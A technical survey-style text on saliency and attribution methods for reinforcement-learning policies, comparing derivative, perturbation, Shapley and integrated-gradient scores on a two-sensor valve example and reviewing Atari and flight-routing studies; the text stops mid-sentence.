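# Saliency and attribution methods for reinforcement learning policies with numerical sensor inputs

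## Policies that read sensors, and three ways to score their inputs

Saliency and attribution methods score how much each input to a trained model mattered to one of its outputs. Researchers developed many of them for neural networks that classify images, where the inputs are pixels and the scores form a heat map over the image. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Much of the saliency work in this field also concerns images, mainly the screens of Atari video games. Many controllers, though, work from a short list of numbers, such as a position, a speed, an angle or a temperature.

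Wang, Mase and Egi (2020), in *Attribution-based Salience Method towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the two existing kinds of saliency for such agents, one based on derivatives and the other on altering the input, do not apply to numerical inputs. They proposed a third kind of score, attribution, and tried it on a crane controller with four sensor readings. Mathematically, their claim is too strong, because neither of the older definitions needs pixels, and both work on a list of two numbers, as the example below shows. But the three kinds of score measure different things and can differ considerably for the same decision.

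### A controller with two sensors

As an example, an agent controls a valve that lets cooling water into a vessel. Once a second, one sensor measures the temperature $T$, in degrees above its target, and another measures the pressure $P$, in bar above its target. The pair $(T, P)$ is the state vector, the list of numbers the agent receives at one time step, and each number is an input (many papers say "feature"). The action is the valve opening $u$, from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). After each action, the vessel moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number the designer has defined to mark good and bad outcomes. Here it might be 1 for every second the vessel stays within safe limits, minus a small penalty for the water used.

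The agent's aim is the return, the total reward from a given moment on. Later rewards usually count for less. In the standard form, which Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, also use, the return at time $t$ is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, three rewards of 1 followed by nothing are worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$.

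A policy is the rule that turns the state vector into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. Learning means searching for a policy with a high expected return. Suppose that training has ended with this one:

$$u = \min(1,\; 0.1T + 0.2P)$$

This policy has only two weights and a ceiling, but they are enough to make the methods disagree. Real policies are more often neural networks with thousands of weights.

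Many agents have no separate policy network and work through Q-values instead. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines the Q-value $Q(s,a)$ as the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The algorithm called Q-learning keeps an estimate of it and corrects the estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

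Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.1$, the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1 and the best estimate in the new state is 6, then the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$. The update moves the estimate a tenth of the way from 5 to 6.4, which gives 5.14. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that learns these estimates. For a valve with only three positions, it would output three Q-values, and the agent would choose the position with the highest one.

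All the methods below score the inputs of a function $f$, so the scores depend on which output is chosen as $f$. This choice matters with a DQN. If the Q-values for shut, half open and open are 2, 5 and 6, and a slight rise in pressure changes them to 1, 4 and 5, every estimate falls by 1 but the chosen action is still "open". Pressure therefore gets a nonzero importance score (the number a method assigns to an input to measure how much it mattered) if $f$ is the Q-value of "open", and a score of zero if $f$ is the chosen action. In the valve example, $f$ is the opening $u$, and the state to explain is $T = 8$, $P = 3$. The weighted sum there is $0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4$, so the ceiling applies and the valve is fully open.

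### Jacobian saliency: the derivative

Jacobian saliency gives input $i$ the score

$$J_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

at the current state $x$. The name comes from the Jacobian, the matrix that holds the derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs. Some researchers keep the sign and others take the absolute value. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, call this derivative "a mathematical definition of saliency", and its appeal is easy to see: it has a precise meaning, and one backward pass through a network yields the score of every input at once.

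For the valve at $(8, 3)$, both derivatives are 0 because the command is saturated, meaning that small changes in the inputs have no effect on it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a single-input example in which the function rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is 0, even though the output differs from its value at $x = 0$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan treat this as a disqualifying fault in an attribution method, although 0 correctly describes the effect of a small change.

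Below the ceiling, the derivatives are nonzero again. At $T = 4$, $P = 1$ they are 0.1 for temperature and 0.2 for pressure, so pressure looks twice as important, but this comparison depends on the units, which are opening per degree and opening per bar. If the pressure sensor reported kilopascals (100 to the bar), its derivative would be 0.002 and temperature would look fifty times as important, even though the valve would behave the same way. This problem hardly arises with images because all pixels share one brightness scale. Multiplying each derivative by the input's typical range removes the dependence on units, but the analyst has to choose that range.

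### Perturbation saliency: the effect of a stated alteration

A perturbation score compares the output at the current state with the output after somebody has altered one input:

$$S_i(x) = f(x) - f(\tilde{x}^{(i)})$$

where $\tilde{x}^{(i)}$ is $x$ with input $i$ blurred, masked or replaced. On Atari screens the usual alteration is a local blur. For the valve, a natural one is to reset a single reading to its target and leave the other alone. Resetting the temperature gives $\min(1, 0.6) = 0.6$, a drop of 0.4. Resetting the pressure gives 0.8, a drop of 0.2.

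These scores add up to 0.6, although the difference between the valve's present position and shut is 1. They fall short because each reading partly compensates when the other is reset, so changing one at a time never reveals their shared contribution. At $T = 10$, $P = 5$, the compensation is complete. Either reading alone would open the valve fully, so resetting just one changes nothing and both scores are 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network with this behaviour to show that derivatives and one-at-a-time perturbations can miss the same inputs.

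The alteration is part of the definition, and a score without it means little. If the alteration halves a reading instead of resetting it, both scores at $(8, 3)$ are 0, because the temperature can fall from 8 to 4, or the pressure from 3 to 1.5, without taking the sum below the ceiling. The way of measuring the change matters as well. Greydanus and colleagues use half the squared distance between the network's outputs before and after the blur:

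$$S_i(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert f(x) - f(\tilde{x}^{(i)})\right\rVert^2$$

For the valve, with readings reset to target, this turns temperature's 0.4 into 0.08 and pressure's 0.2 into 0.02. Temperature now scores four times as high as pressure instead of twice as high, and the scores lose the sign that showed whether each reading pushed the valve open or shut.

### Attribution: dividing the whole difference

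An attribution starts from a baseline, a reference state $x'$, and divides the difference between the current output and the baseline output among the inputs. If $\phi_i$ is the share of input $i$, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

The literature calls this property completeness, efficiency or local accuracy. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that it gives the size and sign of a score a definite meaning. For the valve, a share of 0.4 is 0.4 of valve opening. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline by the way people assign blame, implicitly comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. The obvious baseline for the valve is $(0, 0)$, where both readings are on target and the valve is shut, and the amount to divide is 1. A different baseline would generally give a different division,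 which matters a lot for the crane controller discussed later.

Surveys often group methods by how they compute the scores. Many authors therefore place integrated gradients, an attribution method, with the gradient methods because it takes derivatives. Grouping by what the scores mean is more useful here because it keeps together the scores that obey the sum above.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on how to share the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In this setting the players are the inputs. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the inputs in the set $S$ have their current values and the rest sit at the baseline, minus the output at the baseline itself. With $N$ as the set of all $n$ inputs, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

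$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\Big)$$

The bracket on the right is the change in the output when input $i$ joins the set $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of the inputs. The formula therefore gives the average change in the output when $i$ is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs one by one.

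The valve's two inputs can be added in two orders. Adding temperature first raises the opening from 0 to 0.8, and adding pressure then raises it to 1, so temperature gets 0.8 and pressure gets 0.2. Adding pressure first raises the opening from 0 to 0.6, and adding temperature then raises it to 1, so pressure gets 0.6 and temperature gets 0.4. The averages are 0.6 for temperature and 0.4 for pressure.

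Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms for every possible $v$:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N)$, the whole difference.
- Symmetry: two inputs that make the same change to every set they could join get equal shares.
- Dummy: an input that never changes $v$, whichever others are present, gets 0.
- Additivity: if $v$ is the sum of two value functions, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

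*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sketches why these axioms allow only one set of scores, and the valve illustrates the argument. Its $v$ is the sum of three terms: 0.8 whenever temperature is present, 0.6 whenever pressure is present, and $-0.4$ when both are, which is the amount the ceiling cuts off. Efficiency and the dummy axiom assign the 0.8 to temperature alone and the 0.6 to pressure alone. Efficiency and symmetry split the $-0.4$ equally between the two inputs. Additivity then gives temperature $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ and pressure $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$.

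Exact computation needs $v$ for every subset of the inputs, which means four evaluations for the valve but over a million for 20 inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods that approximate Shapley values. It defines $v(S)$ in terms of the expected output given the known inputs. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so practitioners fill the gaps with values from a set of reference states, which SHAP papers call background data. This treats the inputs as independent, and when they are not, it can produce combinations of readings that the vessel would never show.

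The simplest estimate uses random orderings of the inputs. Each draw picks an ordering and a background state, sets every input to its background value, then switches the inputs to their current values one at a time in that order, recording the change in output at each switch. An input's estimated score is its average change over many draws. With 20 inputs, 100 orderings require 2,100 evaluations of the policy. The estimate is right on average, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orderings. For the valve, ten draws might put temperature first six times, giving estimates of 0.64 and 0.36. These differ slightly from the exact scores but still sum to 1, because the changes in each ordering do.

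KernelSHAP, the best-known member of the family, replaces the orderings with a regression. It samples subsets, evaluates the model on each, and fits a linear model with one coefficient per input, where an input counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Lundberg and Lee derived the weight that each subset must carry for the coefficients to equal the Shapley values:

$$w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

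The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so in practice the fit must match the model exactly on those two sets. On the valve, the two remaining subsets carry equal weight. The method minimises $(0.8-\phi_T)^2 + (0.6-\phi_P)^2$ subject to $\phi_T + \phi_P = 1$, which again gives 0.6 and 0.4. KernelSHAP needs only the policy's outputs, so it works on a decision tree as well as on a neural network. It must be rerun for every state, and an agent passes through many states, so Beechey and Şimşek train a second network to predict the Shapley values of all states.

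### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues divide the same difference another way. They move in a straight line from the baseline to the current state, with all the inputs changing together, and accumulate the derivatives along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

(Here $\alpha$ is the position on the line, not the learning rate.) For the valve, the point at position $\alpha$ is $(8\alpha, 3\alpha)$, where the weighted sum is $1.4\alpha$. The sum reaches the ceiling at $\alpha = 1/1.4$, or about 0.714. The derivatives are 0.1 for temperature and 0.2 for pressure up to that point, and 0 beyond it. Temperature therefore gets $8 \times 0.1 \times 0.714 \approx 0.571$ and pressure gets $3 \times 0.2 \times 0.714 \approx 0.429$. These add up to 1, because adding up the slopes along a line gives the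 total rise.

For a real network, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Ten points are too few even for the valve. Seven of them lie below the ceiling, which gives scores of 0.56 and 0.42 and a total of 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the true difference, and they recommend checking the total and adding points if it is off. The method also needs useful derivatives. If $f$ is the index of the chosen action, it changes only in jumps and its slope is 0 between them, so integrated gradients gives every input a score of 0.

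Shapley values and integrated gradients share several guarantees besides the sum. Both give a score of 0 to any input that the function does not depend on. Both also depend only on how the outputs vary with the inputs, so two networks with different weights but identical behaviour get identical scores. This property is reasonable to want, but it means that neither method describes what happens inside the network.

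### Why the numbers differ

| Score | Temperature | Pressure | Sum | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 0 | 0 | 0 | Effect of a very small change in one reading |
| Reset to target | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Effect of returning one reading to target while the other stays |
| Shapley value | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | Average effect of revealing a reading, over all orders |
| Integrated gradients | 0.571 | 0.429 | 1 | Opening that builds up through a reading as both rise together |

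The derivative is the useful score for an operator who worries about sensor noise of a tenth of a degree. Here it is 0, so noise that small should have little effect on the valve. A maintenance engineer who wants to know what happens if the temperature sensor fails and reports 0 needs the reset score, which is 0.4. Neither score explains why the valve is fully open instead of shut, so the attributions are the sensible choice for that question.

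These scores are misleading when used to answer the wrong question. The two zeros do not mean that the policy ignores its sensors. If the temperature reading returns to target, the valve will close by 0.4, not by the Shapley value of 0.6. All of these numbers describe the policy alone. In the vessel, a fall in temperature would probably lower the pressure too, and the valve would close further than it does when any single input is reset.

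Choosing between Shapley values and integrated gradients is harder, because both divide the same total from the same baseline. The two readings alone would contribute 0.8 and 0.6, and the ceiling removes 0.4 of the combined 1.4. Shapley values take 0.2 from each reading, leaving 0.6 and 0.4. Integrated gradients shrink both contributions by the same factor, leaving about 0.571 and 0.429. Nothing about the valve determines which split is fair. The two methods can also differ much more than this. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to $x_1$, which is the smaller input all along the line, while Shapley values give each input half because the output stays at zero unless both inputs increase. Although they were proposing integrated gradients, they conceded that "it seems somewhat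 subjective to prefer one result over the other".

How often this matters depends on how curved the policy is. At $T = 4$, $P = 1$, well below the ceiling, the reset scores, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give 0.4 for $T$ and 0.2 for $P$, and only the derivative ranks pressure higher. The methods rarely agree this well on trained networks. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a study should report its baseline and how it removes inputs along with its scores.

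### What "attention" means in this literature

Wang and colleagues wanted to understand agents "in terms of the information they attend to for decision making", so they computed a SHAP value for every input at every time step and picked out the high ones. In this sense, an agent attends to whatever inputs the chosen method scores highly. Greydanus and colleagues use the word in the same way when they write that their Pong agent attends to little besides its own paddle, but their scores come from blurring. Selder, Fleig and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up scores over groups of inputs, such as the pixels of a ball or the joint and muscle signals of a simulated arm, and call the result an attention profile. For a plain list of numbers, each input can be its own group. All such claims depend on the scoring method, so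 the valve controller described above attends to nothing at $(8, 3)$ according to the derivative, but mostly to temperature according to Shapley values.

An attention layer is a component of some networks that computes weights and uses them to set how much of each item to pass on. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built one into an Atari agent as a bottleneck, so the agent has to query its view of the screen through it. The weights can be read directly, without a separate scoring method, but they measure only how much of each item got through, not what later layers did with it. They are less informative when the layer is not a bottleneck. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that in a recurrent network with attention, an input can also reach the output through the network's memory, which the attention weights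 leave out.

The third way to score inputs is by human attention, which researchers usually measure by tracking where people look. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared agents' perturbation maps with a model of expert players' gaze on six Atari games. The average correlation was 0.170 for untrained networks and 0.320 after training, so the maps became more like human gaze but remained far from it. Some of the gap arises because a player can keep something in mind without looking at it, which an eye tracker can't record. When Guo and colleagues trained a Breakout agent with a discount factor of 0.9999, so that distant rewards counted almost as much as immediate ones, its map centred on the display of remaining lives, where human players rarely look.

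## Atari agents: gradient and perturbation maps on pixels

Saliency methods entered reinforcement learning through video games, because the best-known agents of the mid-2010s played Atari from the screen. A typical DQN receives the last four frames, shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, so its input is 28,224 brightness values. That is too many importance scores to read as a list, but they form a picture when laid over the screen. Researchers who studied image classifiers were already making such pictures from the derivative of an output with respect to each pixel.

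### The first maps: derivatives of a value

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split a DQN into two branches. One estimates $V(s)$, the return to expect from the current state. The other estimates the advantage $A(s,a)$, which measures how good an action is relative to the others available. The network adds the two, after subtracting the average advantage over all $m$ actions:

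$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \Big(A(s,a) - \tfrac{1}{m}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\Big)$$

"Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning" drew one saliency map for each branch of its network, using the absolute derivatives of the state value $V$ and the best action's advantage with respect to the input pixels. In the racing game Enduro, the value map highlighted the road as far as the horizon, where new cars appear, and the displayed score. The advantage map was nearly empty unless a car was immediately ahead.

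The split separates the value of the state from the advantage of each action, which a plain Q-value combines. In the valve example, a slight rise in pressure changed the Q-values from 2, 5 and 6 to 1, 4 and 5. In a dueling network, $V$ would fall from 4.33 to 3.33 while the centred advantages stayed the same, so pressure would affect the value but not the choice of action.

*Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) used derivatives of a DQN's value prediction to look for faults. In Breakout, the player uses a ball and paddle to clear a wall of bricks and then a second, identical wall, for a maximum of 896 points. The best agents stalled at around 450, roughly one wall. Only the displayed score distinguishes the two walls, so Zahavy and colleagues suspected that the network had tied its value estimates to the score digits. Their maps showed large derivatives at the digits, which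 fits the suspicion but doesn't establish that the digits caused the stall. They proposed training an agent without those pixels as a further check.

Another of their maps comes from Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers and shoots enemies. Its caption reads "A diver is noticed in the saliency map but misunderstood as an enemy". The derivative shows only that the diver's pixels affect the value estimate. The same work also found that the estimates did not rise when a diver was available or on board. This is better evidence of a misunderstanding, and it suggests that the network had not learned that divers are worth collecting.

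### Blurring the screen

Greydanus and colleagues found Jacobian maps hard to read. They attributed this to the gradient, because changing an image along it tends to produce a picture that no game would show. They wanted a perturbation with a visible meaning. Each agent's network has two outputs, an actor that gives a probability for each action and a critic that estimates the return. The procedure for one frame $I$ is as follows.

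1. Make a blurred copy $B$ of the whole frame, using a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels.
2. Pick a location $(i,j)$ and build a mask $M$ around it, a Gaussian bump with a variance of 25, so that its weights fade over about 5 pixels.
3. Mix the two frames pixel by pixel: $I' = I \odot (1-M) + B \odot M$. Suppose a ball pixel has brightness 1 in the frame and 0.1 in the blurred copy. Five pixels from the centre of a mask that peaks at 1, its weight is 0.61, and its new brightness is $0.39 \times 1 + 0.61 \times 0.1 = 0.45$.
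4. Run the network on the mixed frame, with all earlier frames unchanged, and read off the logits, the raw action scores that a softmax function converts into probabilities.
5. Score the location by half the squared distance between the old and new logits. For the critic, use half the squared change in the value estimate.
6. Repeat at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 altered runs for an 80 × 80 frame, and enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the screen.

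The blur makes the ball's position uncertain without adding the hard edges of a grey patch. However, the formula in step 5 can give a positive score even when the policy hasn't changed. Shifting every logit by the same amount doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 describe the same policy as 1, 0 and −1, but the score for that change is $\tfrac12(1+1+1) = 1.5$.

Greydanus and colleagues used the maps to describe agents' strategies. In Space Invaders, an alien lit up in the actor's map and then in the critic's before the agent shot it, which they interpreted as aiming. In Breakout, a spot at the far left of the wall became salient within 20 frames and stayed salient for the next 70 while the agent dug a tunnel there. Maps of a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent showed it ignoring the ghosts, which led the researchers to notice that the agent lost no reward when a ghost caught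 it.

One experiment tested saliency maps on agents deliberately trained to overfit, so the correct result was known in advance. Researchers added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, encoding the move that a strong expert agent would most probably make, and trained agents to predict the expert's moves. Control agents received random hints. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human baselines, and their play looked the same. Their saliency maps differed in all three games tested, with the overfitted agents showing saliency on the hints.

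The maps also helped 31 students who compared two Breakout agents. Without maps, 35.5% picked the control agent as the more robust and 48.4% picked the overfitted one. With maps, 58.1% picked the control agent and 25.8% picked the overfitted one. This is good evidence that blurring can reveal an isolated shortcut that a policy depends on heavily. It doesn't support interpretations such as "aiming", which concern how the agent uses what it sees.

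### SARFA: scoring one action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, objected that such scores are not specific to the action being explained. Their example is a chess position in which the engine Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen takes no part in the tactic, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so older methods mark it as important. They also mark a certain black pawn, because removing it makes a different bishop move more attractive and so changes the policy as a whole.

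Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), has a term for each problem. In the vocabulary used here it is a perturbation score, since its results need not add up to any difference from a baseline. Specificity is the drop in the softmax probability of the chosen action $\hat a$ when an alteration turns state $s$ into $s'$:

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a), \qquad P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}$$

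Relevance measures how little the alteration disturbs the other actions. SARFA computes a softmax over those actions alone, before and after, and takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ between the two distributions, which is 0 when they match and grows as they differ. It sets $K = 1/(1+D)$ and combines the terms by their harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

If an alteration lowers all three of the valve's Q-values (2, 5 and 6) by 1, the probability of "open" stays at 0.72 and the SARFA score is 0, while the squared change is 1.5. If only "open" falls, from 6 to 5, its probability drops to 0.49, $K$ stays at 1 and the SARFA score is 0.38. If instead "shut" rises from 2 to 5, the probability of "open" falls by 0.15 and $K$ falls to 0.54, but the score is still 0.23, compared with 0.25 if $K$ had stayed at 1. Specificity therefore fully solves the queen problem. Relevance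 has a weaker effect because a harmonic mean stays close to twice the smaller term when the other is much larger.

Forty chess players then solved 56.7% of puzzles with no map, 72.4% with SARFA's maps and 40.8% with maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method, so a distracting map can evidently be worse than none. The puzzles test whether a map marks what a human needs to find the right move, and a map could do that well without matching how the agent found it.

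### Changing the game instead of the picture

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims from 11 papers in which researchers had used saliency maps to make claims about agents. In all 46, the researchers took salient areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only 3 of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

Their alternative was to turn each claim into a prediction and test it by altering the game. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the position of every object, so the altered screens could occur in the real game. On two games they computed Jacobian maps, blur maps and object maps, which are made by masking a whole object with the background colour.

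The Breakout test examined the popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. High saliency did not follow the tunnel when the bricks moved sideways, although it should have if the claim were true. Saliency around the tunnel weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right, and reflecting the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the pattern. Whatever the network had learned depended on where the tunnel was.

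For the second test they used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score is often as salient as the player's figure. They froze the display, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals or filled it with random numbers, and compared reward and saliency over 1,000 time steps. Rewards fell by different amounts, often because the agent died early, while saliency on the display hardly changed. Across the three kinds of map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from −0.10 to 0.29. The maps correctly highlighted the display as important, since tampering with it lowered the agent's reward, but they gave almost no indication of how much a particular change would lower it, or why.

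The third claim was that Amidar agents attend to nearby enemies. The blur maps from ordinary play gave this some support, because for all five enemies, saliency rose slightly as the enemy came closer (correlations with distance were between −0.19 and −0.32). When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies directly, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. Presumably, something else that varied with distance had produced the original pattern.

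Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but cannot confirm them. Their tests do not establish what went wrong in each case. The Breakout map may have accurately reflected a network that responds to tunnels on one side only, in which case only people's interpretation of the map was wrong.

### Testing the maps themselves

In *Benchmarking perturbation-based saliency maps for explaining Atari agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) trained DQNs on four games and compared five perturbation methods on 1,000 states from each game, without relying on human readers.

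Huber and colleagues first checked the maps by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a lot. Most did, but the maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method changed less than the others when the output layer became random. Huber and colleagues think this is because the method sums the squared change over all actions. A random output layer will usually still give a large total wherever the layer beneath it changes a lot, so the map keeps much of its shape. Scoring only the chosen action's Q-value largely fixed the problem, while replacing the blur with black circles made little difference.

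The second check measured fidelity, meaning how well the scores match what the policy does when its inputs change. It starts from a screen with every pixel replaced and restores 84 pixels at a time, the most salient first. If the map is good, the network's output should recover early, which gives a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues ran it with black and with random pixels as the replacement, and tracked both the Q-value and the advantage of the chosen action. The averages for Pac-Man are:

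| Map | Q-value, black | Q-value, random | Advantage, black | Advantage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| Greydanus and colleagues' blur | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SARFA with black circles | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random scores | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

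Results vary widely between states, with standard deviations as high as 3.5, but the pattern is clear. Black squares do very well when the test also uses black, but do worse than random scores when it doesn't. Grey squares do the reverse, perhaps because random pixels average out to grey. The original blur stays close to random scores throughout. SARFA does best on the advantage if its alteration suits the test. In Breakout, however, a method that masks whole segments of the image did best on most measures.

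No single map proved to be the faithful one. Each measured how sensitive the network was to one kind of alteration to the input, and maps scored better when they used the same kind as the test. Huber and colleagues advise researchers to decide first whether they want to explain the action or the value, and which kind of alteration is meaningful for their problem.

### A console with known wiring

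All these tests lack a correct map to compare with, because nobody knows what the trained network uses. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) supply a correct answer for a different part of the system, the game console. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 twice in software that can pass derivatives through the processor, memory and graphics chip. On 64 games, both versions matched a reference emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel.

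One demonstration tests which pixels in Space Invaders depend on the joystick. The answer is already known, since pushing right moves the cannon. The ordinary derivative is zero everywhere because the cannon's position is a whole number that changes in jumps. When a smooth approximation replaced the jump, all of the derivative for "right" fell on the cannon. In the reverse direction, the derivative was 35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down.

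An input can therefore completely control an output even when the derivative is zero, and anyone can check this here. However, Maier and colleagues have not yet ranked saliency methods or attached a trained agent. Knowing every wire in the console would not make an agent's network any easier to understand.

### Scores during training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tracked importance scores throughout training instead of inspecting a finished agent. Their main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output's value backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer in turn. They summed each object's scores over 50 fixed states and tracked its share of the total in ten agents for each of four learning algorithms.

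In Breakout, the ball and paddle's share of the saliency rose under all four algorithms, and the shares of the bricks and score display fell, before the agents played noticeably better. Later, the bricks' share climbed back to about 60% in DQN and its variant QR-DQN but stayed near 20% in A2C and PPO. QR-DQN scored about as well as A2C and PPO, so the game score alone would not have revealed this difference.

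Beylier and colleagues then recoloured the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their reward, while A2C and PPO lost almost none. Recolouring the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any agent. This is much stronger evidence than a heat map alone, because the attribution shares predicted which agents would fail, and the experiment could have disproved that prediction. The main Breakout patterns also held when they repeated the analysis with derivatives and with blurring.

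Beylier and colleagues also trained a simulated human arm to press coloured buttons, using both camera images and numerical readings from its joints and muscles. The buttons received a larger share of the attribution scores when they moved around during training than when they stayed in place. Beylier and colleagues infer that agents trained with fixed buttons had come to rely on the joint and muscle readings instead of the images. That is plausible, but the agents with moving buttons averaged −4.5 points, compared with 76.4 for those with fixed buttons, so part of the difference may reflect how poorly they had learned the task.

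### What the recipes assume about pixels

These methods rely on several assumptions that hold for a screen but often fail for a list of sensor readings. The simplest is that all inputs share a unit, so that a map's colours can represent the size of the derivative. This fails for the valve, whose readings are in degrees and bar.

Blurring also assumes that neighbouring inputs are related. Two adjacent pixels usually show the same object, and their average is a plausible brightness, but the order of sensor readings is arbitrary. Blurring the valve's state of 8 degrees and 3 bar would move both numbers towards 5.5, an average of a temperature and a pressure that has no physical meaning. In a longer list, the result would also depend on how the readings were ordered.

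Huber and colleagues' results cast doubt on a related assumption, that blurring a screen removes information without adding any. The problem is clearer for sensors, because any number that replaces a reading is itself a reading. A speed of 0, for example, means that the vehicle has stopped, and a policy may respond strongly to that.

People interpret a heat map by recognising the objects under its bright patches, such as the ball, rather than by reading the scores of single pixels. Sensor readings are already named, which removes one way to misread the scores. But viewers also lose a rough check on quality, because a bad heat map often looks like noise, while a bar chart of four sensor scores looks tidy even when the scores are meaningless.

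Of the methods in this history, only the Gaussian blur supports Wang, Mase and Egi's claim that derivatives and perturbations do not suit numerical inputs, because blurring needs neighbouring pixels. The derivative needs only a differentiable policy, and the 2015 and 2016 formulas are not specific to images. A later section covers how they perform on a flight-routing agent and a robot arm.

Other perturbations also don't rely on neighbouring inputs. Greydanus and colleagues dropped the blur when they scored their agents' memory, a vector of 256 numbers with no spatial order, and instead shrank the whole vector by 1%. Puri and colleagues removed chess pieces from the board. Huber and colleagues expect their findings about the scoring formulas to hold for non-visual inputs as long as the agent chooses from a fixed set of actions. SARFA's softmax needs a list of actions to compare, so the method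 would work for a valve with three positions but would need a new formula for one that can open to any degree.

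## A flight-routing agent and a robot arm: gradient-type scores on raw numbers

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) applies Jacobian saliency to an agent that steers a simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone.

The airspace is a square with sides of 40 nautical miles. The aircraft starts at (20, 39) and has to reach (20, 0). A circular no-fly zone with a radius of 5 miles lies between them, centred on (20, 20). The agent has six inputs: the aircraft's coordinates $x$ and $y$, its distance to the target, its heading in degrees, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. At each step it turns 5 degrees left, turns 5 degrees right or flies straight on, and a DQN with two hidden layers of 128 neurons estimates a Q-value for each option. The reward is −200 for entering the zone, −50 for touching the edge of the grid,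 −2 for moving away from the target, and up to 200 for reaching it.

The importance score of input $i$ is the derivative of the largest Q-value:

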